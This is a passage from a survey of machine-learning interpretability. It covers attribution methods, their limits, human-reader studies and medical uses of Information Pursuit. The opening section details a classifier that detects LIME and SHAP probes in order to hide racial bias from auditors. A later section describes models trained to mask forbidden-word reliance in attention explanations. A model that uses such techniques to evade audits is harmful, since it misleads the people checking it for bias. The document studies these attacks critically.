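The rule f is biased and uses only race or gender, while ψ uses a harmless feature. A random forest, trained to tell real records from altered ones, decides which rule to use. It would apply f to real people's records and mostly apply ψ to the altered records that the explanation method tests.

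The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the most important, and how often the disguised classifier gave the same prediction as the biased rule on real data.

| Data | LIME fooled | Same prediction | SHAP fooled | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (defendants) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (US communities) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
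| German Credit (loan applicants) | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME is close to perfect. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the weight on the harmless feature became 0.42. The attack on SHAP is less effective than the "SHAP fooled" column suggests. On the community data, the disguised classifier disagreed with the biased rule a quarter of the time. If the two rules agree half the time by chance, the classifier was applying the harmless rule to about half of the real communities, so SHAP's explanation was partly correct. The attack on SHAP was also weaker when ψ combined two harmless features. Race then dropped from the top rank for only 67% of defendants, because Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, which is spread over several features when no single one explains the output.

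The attack requires a dishonest developer who knows which explanation method the auditor will use. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found combinations of the two methods that detect the bias substantially better than either does alone. The disguised classifier labels nearly every African-American defendant high-risk and nearly everyone else low-risk, so an auditor with real records could find the bias without an explanation method, by tabulating predictions by race.

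The network that answers a query predictor's questions is a black box, so it could answer differently when it detects a test. This can't happen with some other readable models, such as a published list of three rules about age and prior offences, where any extra branch would be visible.

### What an attribution score leaves open

Attribution scores can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature by that feature's function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users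 often regard as strengths.

A model with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, compared with a baseline average of 40%. Completeness forces the score for income to be +0.2. The score is the same whether a small raise would improve the applicant's chance or reduce it, because it depends on two output levels and not on the slope at the applicant's income. With more features, the proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and bends it far away, where the baseline lies, until the score takes any value one likes. For any two ways the model might behave near the input, a user who sees only the scores then faces

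specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present and specificity the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Flipping a coin does equally well.

The theorem requires a class of models with this kind of flexibility. Neural networks have it but weighted sums don't, so SHAP still describes a weighted sum correctly. Explanations might also be more reliable for typical models than for the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well explanations predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on both tests. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The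 image result matters less because hardly anyone needs to know the effect of a single pixel.

The paper's conclusions are less pessimistic than its title suggests. It proves that using the gradient gives correct answers to questions about sufficiently small changes to a feature. For larger changes, it recommends modifying the feature, rerunning the model and checking the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of features cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect, which Rudin uses to argue that good simple models exist. Suppose income and debt ratio are strongly correlated, and two equally accurate credit models differ only in which feature they rely on more. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other. A stable ranking, which stays the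 same when the model is retrained with a new random seed, must give the same order for both. Only a tie avoids this conflict, but a complete ranking orders every pair of features and so does not allow ties. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature-importance rankings in 68%. In an idealised calculation for boosted trees with two equally useful features whose correlation is ρ, the feature that the first tree happens to split on gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, or 2.8 times at ρ = 0.8. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models cuts the share of rankings that flip to below 1% and reports such features as tied. But the average describes the whole set of retrained models, not the single model that a bank would use.

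Readable models also have this problem. The Lasso, a method that fits a weighted sum and sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, and a new sample may reverse the choice. The weights still describe each fitted model correctly, but the model itself changes, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat any single model's explanation as a fact about the world. Query chains probably have the same problem, since retraining could change which of two nearly equivalent questions IP selects.

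### How much a masked input can reveal

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, apply the mathematics of communication to LIME and KernelSHAP. Each run of the black box on a masked input (one with some features blanked out) carries a limited number of bits about which features matter. If k of d features matter, the number of possible answers is the number of ways to choose k from d, and its logarithm is the number of bits the explanation must supply. With T runs and a capacity of C bits per run, reliable recovery requires

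log₂(ways to choose k from d) / T < C

The probability of error approaches 1 as T grows if the rate is above capacity, no matter which procedure turns the outputs into an explanation. An exhaustive search over every possible set succeeds almost surely if the rate is below capacity.

This budget depends heavily on resolution. Suppose the important region covers a tenth of an image. If the image is divided into 60 segments, identifying the six important ones takes about 26 bits, or 0.03 bits per run over 800 runs. If it is divided into 10,000 pixels, identifying the important 1,000 takes about 4,700 bits, or 5.9 per run. Using 800 runs on a photograph of an astronaut, Karakaya and Ercetin recovered the face region from about 60 segments but not from individual pixels. With 300 runs, the maps deteriorated beyond roughly 150 segments and were almost useless near 300 segments.

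Practical methods do even worse than the theoretical limit. In a test with 12 features, two of which mattered, exhaustive search succeeded with about the predicted number of runs. The Lasso, representing LIME, needed more, and ordinary least squares, representing KernelSHAP, needed the most.

A developer can still work within the limit by running the network more times or using larger segments. The capacity also depends on Karakaya and Ercetin's assumption that the noise is random. A trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, so most of this "noise" is the error from describing the network as a weighted sum. Their "black box" for the astronaut image was only a sum of brightness over the face, with noise added. Gradient methods avoid the limit because they use the network's internal workings and need no masks.

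### The direct test against Information Pursuit

In their 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared IP with two post hoc methods, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), applied to a network trained on the same black-and-white images. For each image, they counted the 3 × 3 patches IP had used and took the same number from each method's attribution map. They repeatedly picked the patch with the highest average absolute score and set its pixels' scores to zero. A variational autoencoder then predicted the label from the chosen patches alone.

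| Accuracy from the chosen patches (%) | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP | 96.8 | 91.0 | 85.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| DeepSHAP, absolute | 84.8 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 78.5 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 70.4 | 84.7 | 65.0 |

IP did best by a clear margin on MNIST and a narrow one on KMNIST, but did worse than DeepSHAP on clothing images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that attribution methods do worse because they were not designed to produce explanations sufficient for the prediction.

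That may be right, but the scoring favours IP. IP picks the patches that are most informative about the label according to its own generative model, and a model of the same kind then scores those patches. IP's row is its ordinary test accuracy. IP also set the number of patches, stopping when its own model had enough information.

The more serious problem is that the test measures how well the patches predict the correct label, whereas the post hoc methods are supposed to explain a particular network. If that network misclassifies a pullover as a shirt, a faithful explanation should contain the patches that led to the "shirt" output, but the scoring counts this as a failure. A perfectly faithful attribution map could therefore score worse in the comparison, and readers can't tell from the table whether a low-scoring map is faithful or misrepresents the network.

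The choice of baseline may also have handicapped integrated gradients. With the common all-black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, so the method can't assign importance to an empty patch. IP can, which matters because a gap often identifies a handwritten digit.

DeepSHAP also had an advantage, because it scores the patches after the network has processed the whole image and predicted a class, while IP selects each patch using only the earlier ones. This may explain why, on clothing images, DeepSHAP's few patches gave 88.4% accuracy, while IP's probability model reached only 87.6% even with every patch in the image. DeepSHAP most likely picks out patches that favour the class the network has already predicted, so the selection itself carries some information about that prediction.

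A test of faithfulness would examine the explained network itself. In their 2025 tutorial, Chattopadhyay and colleagues list two such tests. One deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the output falls compared with deleting others. The other keeps only the highest-scoring features and measures how much of the output returns. A query predictor passes the second test automatically, because its classifier never receives anything outside the chain. The 2022 test also favours IP, because it rewards what IP optimises. A fairer comparison would test whether people can use each explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

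### Designed models with misleading explanations

Some models that are interpretable by design have failed tests much like those that saliency maps failed. A prototype network's explanation is that part of a photograph "looks like" one of its prototypes. But the network compares internal vectors, and two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that deliberately crafted noise, and even ordinary JPEG compression artifacts, can lead such a network to matches that make no sense to a human viewer. In such cases, the explanation correctly identifies the prototype that scored highest, but it is false that the patch looks like that prototype.

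Attention weights can mislead people about which words a model relies on. In many language models, these weights set how much each word's representation draws on every other word's, and developers have presented them as a built-in explanation. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put almost no attention on forbidden words, such as those that indicate gender, while still relying on them, with little loss of accuracy. This is possible because an earlier layer can copy information, such as the gender of "she", into the representation of a neighbouring word, which the model can then attend to instead. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that attention is only a small part of the computation, so the weights don't determine the prediction.

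As an explanation, a query chain is safer than attention in one respect, because its answers determine the label. But it shares the weakness of prototypes. The words of a question describe what a person would look for, and the network answering it may respond to something else.

### The case for explaining afterwards

Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who criticize post hoc methods, acknowledge in the tutorial that these methods need no retraining and leave the model's accuracy intact. In the 2022 experiments, query sets lowered accuracy by 6 points on birds and 15 on headlines. Post hoc methods also need no concept list or concept labels, and they are often the only option for a system already in use. For example, a hospital can't redesign the software built into a scanner it has bought, but it can alter the images and watch the output.

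Post hoc explanations are also not uniformly unreliable. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation tests, but gradients pass. The disguised classifier fools LIME and KernelSHAP, which probe the model with artificial inputs. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, but not to the gradient when changes to the input are small. A developer who starts from a precise question can often choose a method that answers it, or skip attribution and test the model directly. Calling post hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", as Rudin suggests, would remove much of the confusion.

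Direct tests have limits too. Blanking out part of an image creates a picture unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Changing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination.

Query predictors also need methods for explaining black boxes, because the network that answers their questions is itself a black box. To check whether the answer to "Is the belly yellow?" depends on the belly, for instance, a developer can recolour the belly grey in a photograph and ask again. If the answer is still "yes", the network is inferring it from the rest of the bird.

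## Studies with human readers

Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether readable answers help the people who read them. "Help" can mean at least three things. Readers may be able to predict the model's output, which researchers call simulating the model. They may notice when the output is wrong. They may also make better decisions with the model than people working alone or with a black box.

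A reader can be good at predicting a classifier's output but bad at catching its mistakes. Suppose a network detects a crest on a bird that doesn't have one, so the classifier picks a crested species. A reader who knows the classifier well will predict that choice correctly. To catch the mistake, the reader has to check the photograph for a crest, and knowing how the classifier works doesn't help with that.

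### Apartment prices with and without the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 American crowd workers. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features.

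The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. All versions of the model made the same prediction for each of the ten typical apartments, so differences between the four groups came only from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants in these four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

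| Average difference, typical apartments ($ thousands) | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's prediction, compared with the prediction | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Own estimate, compared with the model's prediction | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Own estimate, compared with the actual price | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |

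A short visible formula made the model much easier to simulate, but people who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at simulating the model than people who saw no formula. Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to use it better. Those with the short visible formula followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model, although doing so would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the average participant. Having any model reduced participants' error by $83,000 to $99,000.

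The last apartment tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The groups that could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than the groups that couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the model's formula also made larger errors than people who used the model with its formula hidden, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

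A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the visible formula no longer did harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't see it, but there was no significant difference among people who got the message.

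Query chains might cause the same problem. A reader who concentrates on a chain's 15 answers could miss the one odd feature that none of the questions covered. But a chain has no coefficients to work through, so it may be less distracting than a formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that systems could flag unusual inputs, prompt users for their own estimate first, and hide the model's workings until users request them.

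### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the explanation itself. They wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 crowd workers and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over an answer. Participants predicted a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation followed the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the result of that check.

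Each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. An extra line of rules added about 1 second, and an extra term in each rule's conclusion added about 2. Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect. Giving a concept its own name and definition also made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling it out wherever it applied. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite.

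None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and the practice questions had already screened out the people most likely to struggle. The type of question mattered more. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got them wrong more often. A user of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) faces this kind of question when deciding whether a correction would matter, although the program can compute the answer.

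If these times carry over to query chains, one unfamiliar term slows a reader as much as five or six extra lines. A chain of 15 everyday questions could then be easier to read than a chain of five that a birder would have to explain, even though the shorter chain would rank as easier by number of questions.

### Prototypes and heatmaps on the same tasks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared three models that are interpretable by design with GradCAM, a post hoc heatmap method. The three models were BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions and shows it as a heatmap; ProtoPNet, a prototype network; and ProtoTree, which looks for a prototype at each node of a decision tree. The project ran 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers.

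In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes, with the names hidden, and picked the correct class. For GradCAM and BagNet, they also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. The results for bird photographs were:

| Share of answers (%) | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
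|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a right prediction to be right | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Judged a wrong prediction to be right | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the correct class, model right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the correct class, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Picked the model's choice, model right | 69.2 | 50.4 | – | – |
| Picked the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | – | – |

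With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The GradCAM heatmaps helped them identify the model's choice but not catch its errors. When the model was wrong, they identified its choice 54% of the time, but they identified the correct class only 26% of the time, which is about chance.

Neither approach was better overall. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped participants separate right from wrong predictions better than GradCAM did in the agreement task, but GradCAM did best in the distinction task when the model was right. BagNet's result counts against the idea that a faithful explanation is enough. The model always predicts the class with the most evidence in its heatmap, so a reader can in principle see the prediction directly, but participants often couldn't tell which of the four heatmaps was strongest.

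ProtoTree is the closest of the four to a query chain, because it reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no decisions. The full tree had 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. They picked the correct class 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They scored 86.5% on questions about a simple tree, so they could follow one. They probably had trouble judging whether a prototype was present, since their similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's. Questions in words might avoid some of this difficulty, because a reader asked "Is the belly yellow?" knows what to look for.

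*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked for overly fine ratings of vague qualities, hid the models' activation values, and grouped prototypes by class in a way that many such models don't. These are fair reasons to doubt the prototype models' exact scores, but they don't explain BagNet's result. Newer prototype-style models may also be easier to read. In *InfoDisent* (2024), 60 participants per dataset saw explanations for a model's two most activated classes and did better than chance on both birds and ImageNet. This doesn't show that the explanations worked better than another method's.

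### People working with concept models

A useful control is to let people study a model's behaviour without an explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared this control with two kinds of explanation in a study of 240 participants. They used computer-generated images for which they knew how much each attribute mattered to the classifier. Participants who only compared images and the classifier's predictions identified the relevant attributes better than those who received concept-based explanations. Participants who received counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction, did about as well overall as those without explanations, and better on some attributes.

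The largest test of CBMs as decision aids is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which analysed data from 705 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. In the first of its two studies, 363 people each classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate. One group worked alone, another saw the model's label, a third also saw six concepts such as "time pressure", and the fourth could change those concepts and see the model's updated label. The researchers chose the emails so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

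People working alone were right 76% of the time. The label raised this to 81%, and the concepts raised it to 83%, whether or not people could change them. The three groups with help did not differ significantly. On the emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is direct evidence that readable concepts can help people catch errors, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). The improvement hardly affected overall accuracy because a gain of 13 points on a fifth of the emails adds only 2.6 points.

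In the second study, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, a less familiar task with more clear-cut concepts. From both studies, the paper concludes that CBMs can beat unaided people and label-only help, but only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively interact with the model. The last condition needs caution because people were randomly assigned to the interactive group but chose for themselves whether to change anything, and those who did may also have looked harder at the birds.

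People also change concepts for reasons other than fixing mistakes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied both experts and lay people. The experts divided their interventions almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features, and intervened less often over time. Lay people with accurate models mostly made adjustments, and their recall of the concepts eventually improved. The paper interprets this as people learning how the model behaved. If so, experiments in which a program corrects every wrong concept leave out many of the reasons people intervene. Boredom could also explain part of the decline in interventions, although lay people kept intervening more when the concepts were wrong.

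### The missing tests of query chains

Researchers appear to have done little testing of query chains on people. The argument that the chains are readable is based mostly on the wording of the questions, and the same is true for the learned queries of Kolek and colleagues.

In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) propose a more exact standard, under which a chain is interpretable only if a user given any image can tell whether it would have produced the same answers. "Mammal: yes" meets this standard, but the score of −1.35 that CLIP gave one of their example photographs for "ingredients label" does not, because nobody knows which other images would get that score. They therefore trained a network called Concept-QA to answer yes or no, and checked its answers against their own annotations. This check shows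 how often the answers are correct, but not whether a reader can use the chain.

Their standard could easily become an experiment. Participants would see a chain and several new photographs, and pick the photographs that fit the chain. In a second task, they could give the new prediction after one answer is changed. A third could include chains with false answers, to test whether participants notice them. Only some participants should see the posterior, because a probability that climbs to 99% may persuade people even when it is badly overconfident, as it was on clothing images. A control group that saw only the label would show whether the chain adds anything.

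### Preference and trust

People often like explanations more than they benefit from them. At the end of the *HIVE* studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk uses. By that standard, the 6.4 points that Information Pursuit lost on birds would be slightly too large a loss. But the question was hypothetical, and the participants had just accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned their scores.

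People's stated trust in a model may not match how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the short visible formula than in the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment. Lower trust can also be justified. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* suggests that inaccurate concepts may undermine trust in the model.

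Some papers now replace most of the human judges with a language model. Yamaguchi and Nishida had GPT-5-mini compare the statements from their relational model with lists of isolated concepts, and it chose the statements more than 90% of the time. Two people who checked 100 examples agreed with 96% of its choices. This supports using the model as a stand-in for human opinion about which explanation looks better, but gives little evidence of whether either explanation would help someone catch a mistake.

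### From short tasks to professional work

These experiments isolate causes well. When researchers randomly assign people to different presentations of the same predictions, a difference in their behaviour must come from the presentation or from chance. Researchers achieve this control partly by removing what professionals rely on most. The alien rules exclude prior knowledge, and *HIVE* hides the class names and uses birds that most participants can't identify. Its studies took about 7 to 14 minutes on average, too little time for participants to learn how a model tends to behave.

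Experts may use the same explanation quite differently from crowd workers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, the experts said they gave the model's predictions little weight, which suggests they preferred their own intuition. An explanation can't improve a decision much if the person ignores the model. Because experts know what the answers should be, they might also catch errors that crowd workers miss.

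Laboratory tasks also contain more errors than a good model would make in use. The email model was right 92.3% of the time on its full test set, but participants saw a version that was right 80% of the time. At the higher accuracy, the same 13-point gain on wrong predictions would raise overall accuracy by only about 1 point. That point could still matter a lot if each error did serious harm, but an experiment would need far more than ten cases per person to detect it. People who rarely see a mistake may also stop checking for one.

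## Evidence from medicine

Papers on Information Pursuit (IP) often use a doctor as their example, because doctors also ask questions and order tests one at a time until they are confident of a diagnosis. Researchers have tried the method on lists of symptoms, radiology reports and exam cases. These experiments measured accuracy on stored or simulated records, and no clinician used the systems. Hospitals do use a simpler related method, a score that adds points for six yes-or-no items.

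### Checking symptoms

In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested variational IP, in which a trained network picks each question, on synthetic patients from the SymCAT collection. The program starts with one symptom the patient reports, then asks about others. For a patient with itchy skin, it first asked more about the skin. The eleventh question revealed painful urination, which left two main candidates, genital herpes and balanitis (an inflammation of the penis). Later answers ruled out symptoms typical of balanitis, and the program gave genital herpes a probability of 80%.

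The table gives accuracy after 20 questions. BSODA picks questions with a generative model, and REFUEL learns to pick them by trial and error.

| Accuracy (%) | Possible questions | Variational IP | BSODA | REFUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymCAT, 200 diseases | 328 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| SymCAT, 300 diseases | 349 | 59.9 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| SymCAT, 400 diseases | 355 | 51.3 | 44.6 | 43.8 |
| MuZhi | 66 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
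| Dxy | 41 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 75.7 |

Variational IP leads on the synthetic patients, although its lead shrinks from 12.5 points to 6.7 as the list of diseases grows. The generative method does slightly better on the two small collections, MuZhi and Dxy, but the difference on Dxy is half a point, well within variational IP's variation between runs. Twenty questions also cover almost half of the possible questions in Dxy, so the choice of questions matters less there.

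Neither this kind of accuracy nor the IP rule accounts for how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a deadly disease and is otherwise equally likely to have either of two harmless rashes. A question that settles whether the patient has the deadly disease gives 0.08 bits of information on average, while one that separates the rashes gives about 1 bit. IP selects the rash question first, and with a stopping threshold of 0.1 bits it would never select the question about the deadly disease. A doctor would probably ask about the deadly disease early. A developer could weight diseases by their severity, but the system would then be maximising something other than information.

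### Classifying radiology reports

*IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied variational IP to radiologists' reports on chest x-rays. The program uses only the text of the report, not the x-ray itself, to predict whether a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs, is present.

Ge and colleagues drew their queries from the reports themselves. They split more than 220,000 reports from the public collection MIMIC-CXR into 660,000 sentences and extracted 590,000 short facts, such as "increased bibasilar opacities" (cloudy areas at the base of both lungs). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extracted facts from a sample of the sentences, and a small language model trained on those examples processed the rest. Another network turned each fact into 128 numbers, so that facts with similar meanings lay close together. A clustering program then grouped the facts, and the researchers kept the one nearest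 the centre of each group. After they removed near-duplicates, 520 facts remained, and each became a query about whether a report supports that fact.

A language model called Flan-T5-large answers the queries. It takes the report and one fact as input and outputs "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is needed because a radiologist may not mention the heart, even though the x-ray shows it. The series of queries ends when the program's confidence reaches 85% or after 200 queries.

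The main results use average precision. The program ranks all the reports by how likely they are to contain the finding. At each report that does contain it, the researchers calculate the share of reports ranked so far that contain the finding, then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of reports that contain the finding. The black box in the comparison is CXR-BERT, a language model trained on medical text. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned either its last layer or the whole network.

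| Average precision | CBM | IP-CRR | CXR-BERT, last layer | CXR-BERT, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.947 | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.984 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.345 | 0.578 | 0.361 | 0.992 |
| Support devices | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.791 | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.964 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| Pneumonia | 0.432 | 0.468 | 0.449 | 0.641 |

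IP-CRR beat the CBM on every finding. It scored 0.012 below the fully tuned black box on lung opacity and 0.41 below it on calcified aorta. Ge and colleagues attribute the black box's advantage to its complex architecture and fine-tuning, but it had both on lung opacity too, so they don't by themselves explain why the gap was so much larger on calcified aorta.

The query set is a more likely cause. Radiologists describe opacities in many ways, so several of the 520 facts probably concern them. Remarks about calcium in the aorta are more specialised, and the clustering program may have grouped them with other remarks about the aorta and kept a single fact that doesn't mention calcium. The classifier would then have to infer calcification from other facts that tend to accompany it, while a network that reads every word can use the phrase itself. CXR-BERT scored only 0.361 on this finding when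 the researchers tuned just its last layer, which suggests that a general-purpose summary of a report easily loses such a detail.

Wrong answers may also contribute, since Flan-T5 may be unreliable even if the right query is in the set. When Ge and colleagues asked Flan-T5 directly whether a report showed a calcified aorta, its average precision was 0.073. Adding one query about aortic calcium and checking Flan-T5's answers by hand would show which explanation is correct.

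These scores also come from a predictor that uses all 520 answers, too many for anyone to read comfortably. Shorter chains do well on lung opacity, the easiest finding, with average precision of nearly 0.95 after 30 questions and 0.97 after 100. For most findings, the program needed fewer than 150 questions to reach 95% confidence, but even a chain of 100 questions is far longer than a typical radiology report.

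### Questions that restate the diagnosis

The paper's opening example concerns cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The program checks whether the report supports statements such as "moderately enlarged heart shadow", "slightly enlarged heart contour" and "normal shape heart", then predicts with 99% confidence that the patient does not have cardiomegaly.

These questions ask for the diagnosis in different words. An explanation would give the grounds for the judgement, such as how wide the heart is compared with the chest. The radiologist made that judgement before writing the report, so the program only has to find it there. The chain resembles the circular bird query "Is it a blue jay?", but it could still help someone checking labels by showing which statement in the report a label is based on.

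The example fails even as a check of that kind. The report printed beside it does not describe the heart's size or shape. The closest it comes is "mediastinal and hilar contours are stable", which refers to the outline of the middle of the chest. Stable means unchanged since an earlier x-ray, so an enlarged heart can also be stable. The correct answer to "slightly enlarged heart contour" is therefore "unknown", but Flan-T5 output "no", and it output "yes" for "normal shape heart". The prediction may well be correct, but the 99% confidence rests on answers that the report does not support. A user would discover this only by reading the report, which is six or seven sentences long.

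Ge and colleagues did not test whether radiologists would notice such answers. A reader study could give one group of radiologists reports with their chains, some of which contain unsupported answers, give another group only the reports and labels, and compare the errors each group catches.

### A simulated doctor and patient

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* uses a setup closer to a consultation. Its cases come from MediQ, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and each has a question, four possible answers and a list of facts about the patient. The same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays both doctor and patient. The doctor starts with the exam question, the four options and a line of background, such as "A 25-year-old woman comes to the physician for a routine examination". The patient answers the doctor's questions from the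 list of facts.

At each step, conformal IP picks the question predicted to leave the fewest plausible options. In one case, the first question was about the moisture of the patient's mucous membranes, which were dry. Questioning stops when the estimated uncertainty falls below a threshold. The doctor model then picks one of the four options and writes a paragraph explaining the choice.

The experiment covered 290 cases in internal medicine, 217 in paediatrics and 108 in neurology. Conformal IP was more accurate than ordinary IP at every step in the first two specialties and about equally accurate in neurology, where it had only 36 cases to set its thresholds. The paper compares both methods with the same model given all the facts at once, treats that model's accuracy as an upper bound, and describes conformal IP's accuracy as competitive with it.

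The main weakness is that the questions came from each patient's own record. The researchers first tried one list of questions for all patients, but the patient model often had no answer, so they turned each fact in a patient's record into a question. The doctor model then chose from a list written for that patient. If the list includes "What is the serum ferritin level in ng/mL?", someone has already decided that iron stores were worth measuring. Exam writers seldom include a test result for no reason, so the list can give clues to the diagnosis before the patient model has answered anything.

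A menu that depends on the patient also removes ordinary IP's guarantee that the choice of question reveals nothing new about the label. The experiment shows that conformal IP can put useful questions in a good order, but it doesn't test whether the method can generate those questions, as a real doctor does when thinking of the ferritin test.

The transcript also explains the prediction less completely than a chain of bird attributes does, because the doctor model combines the answers with medical knowledge it learned in training, and nobody can read how it combines them. The model's closing paragraph is a post hoc explanation and may not match the reasons for its choice.

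### A score that doctors add up by hand

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign, which doctors can detect only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and hospitals have a limited number of machines. Struck, Ustun and colleagues used 5,427 recordings to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a patient's risk of seizures (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017). Rudin, the critic of black boxes, was one of the researchers.

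| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be short seizures | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Isolated discharges of a kind linked to epilepsy | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |

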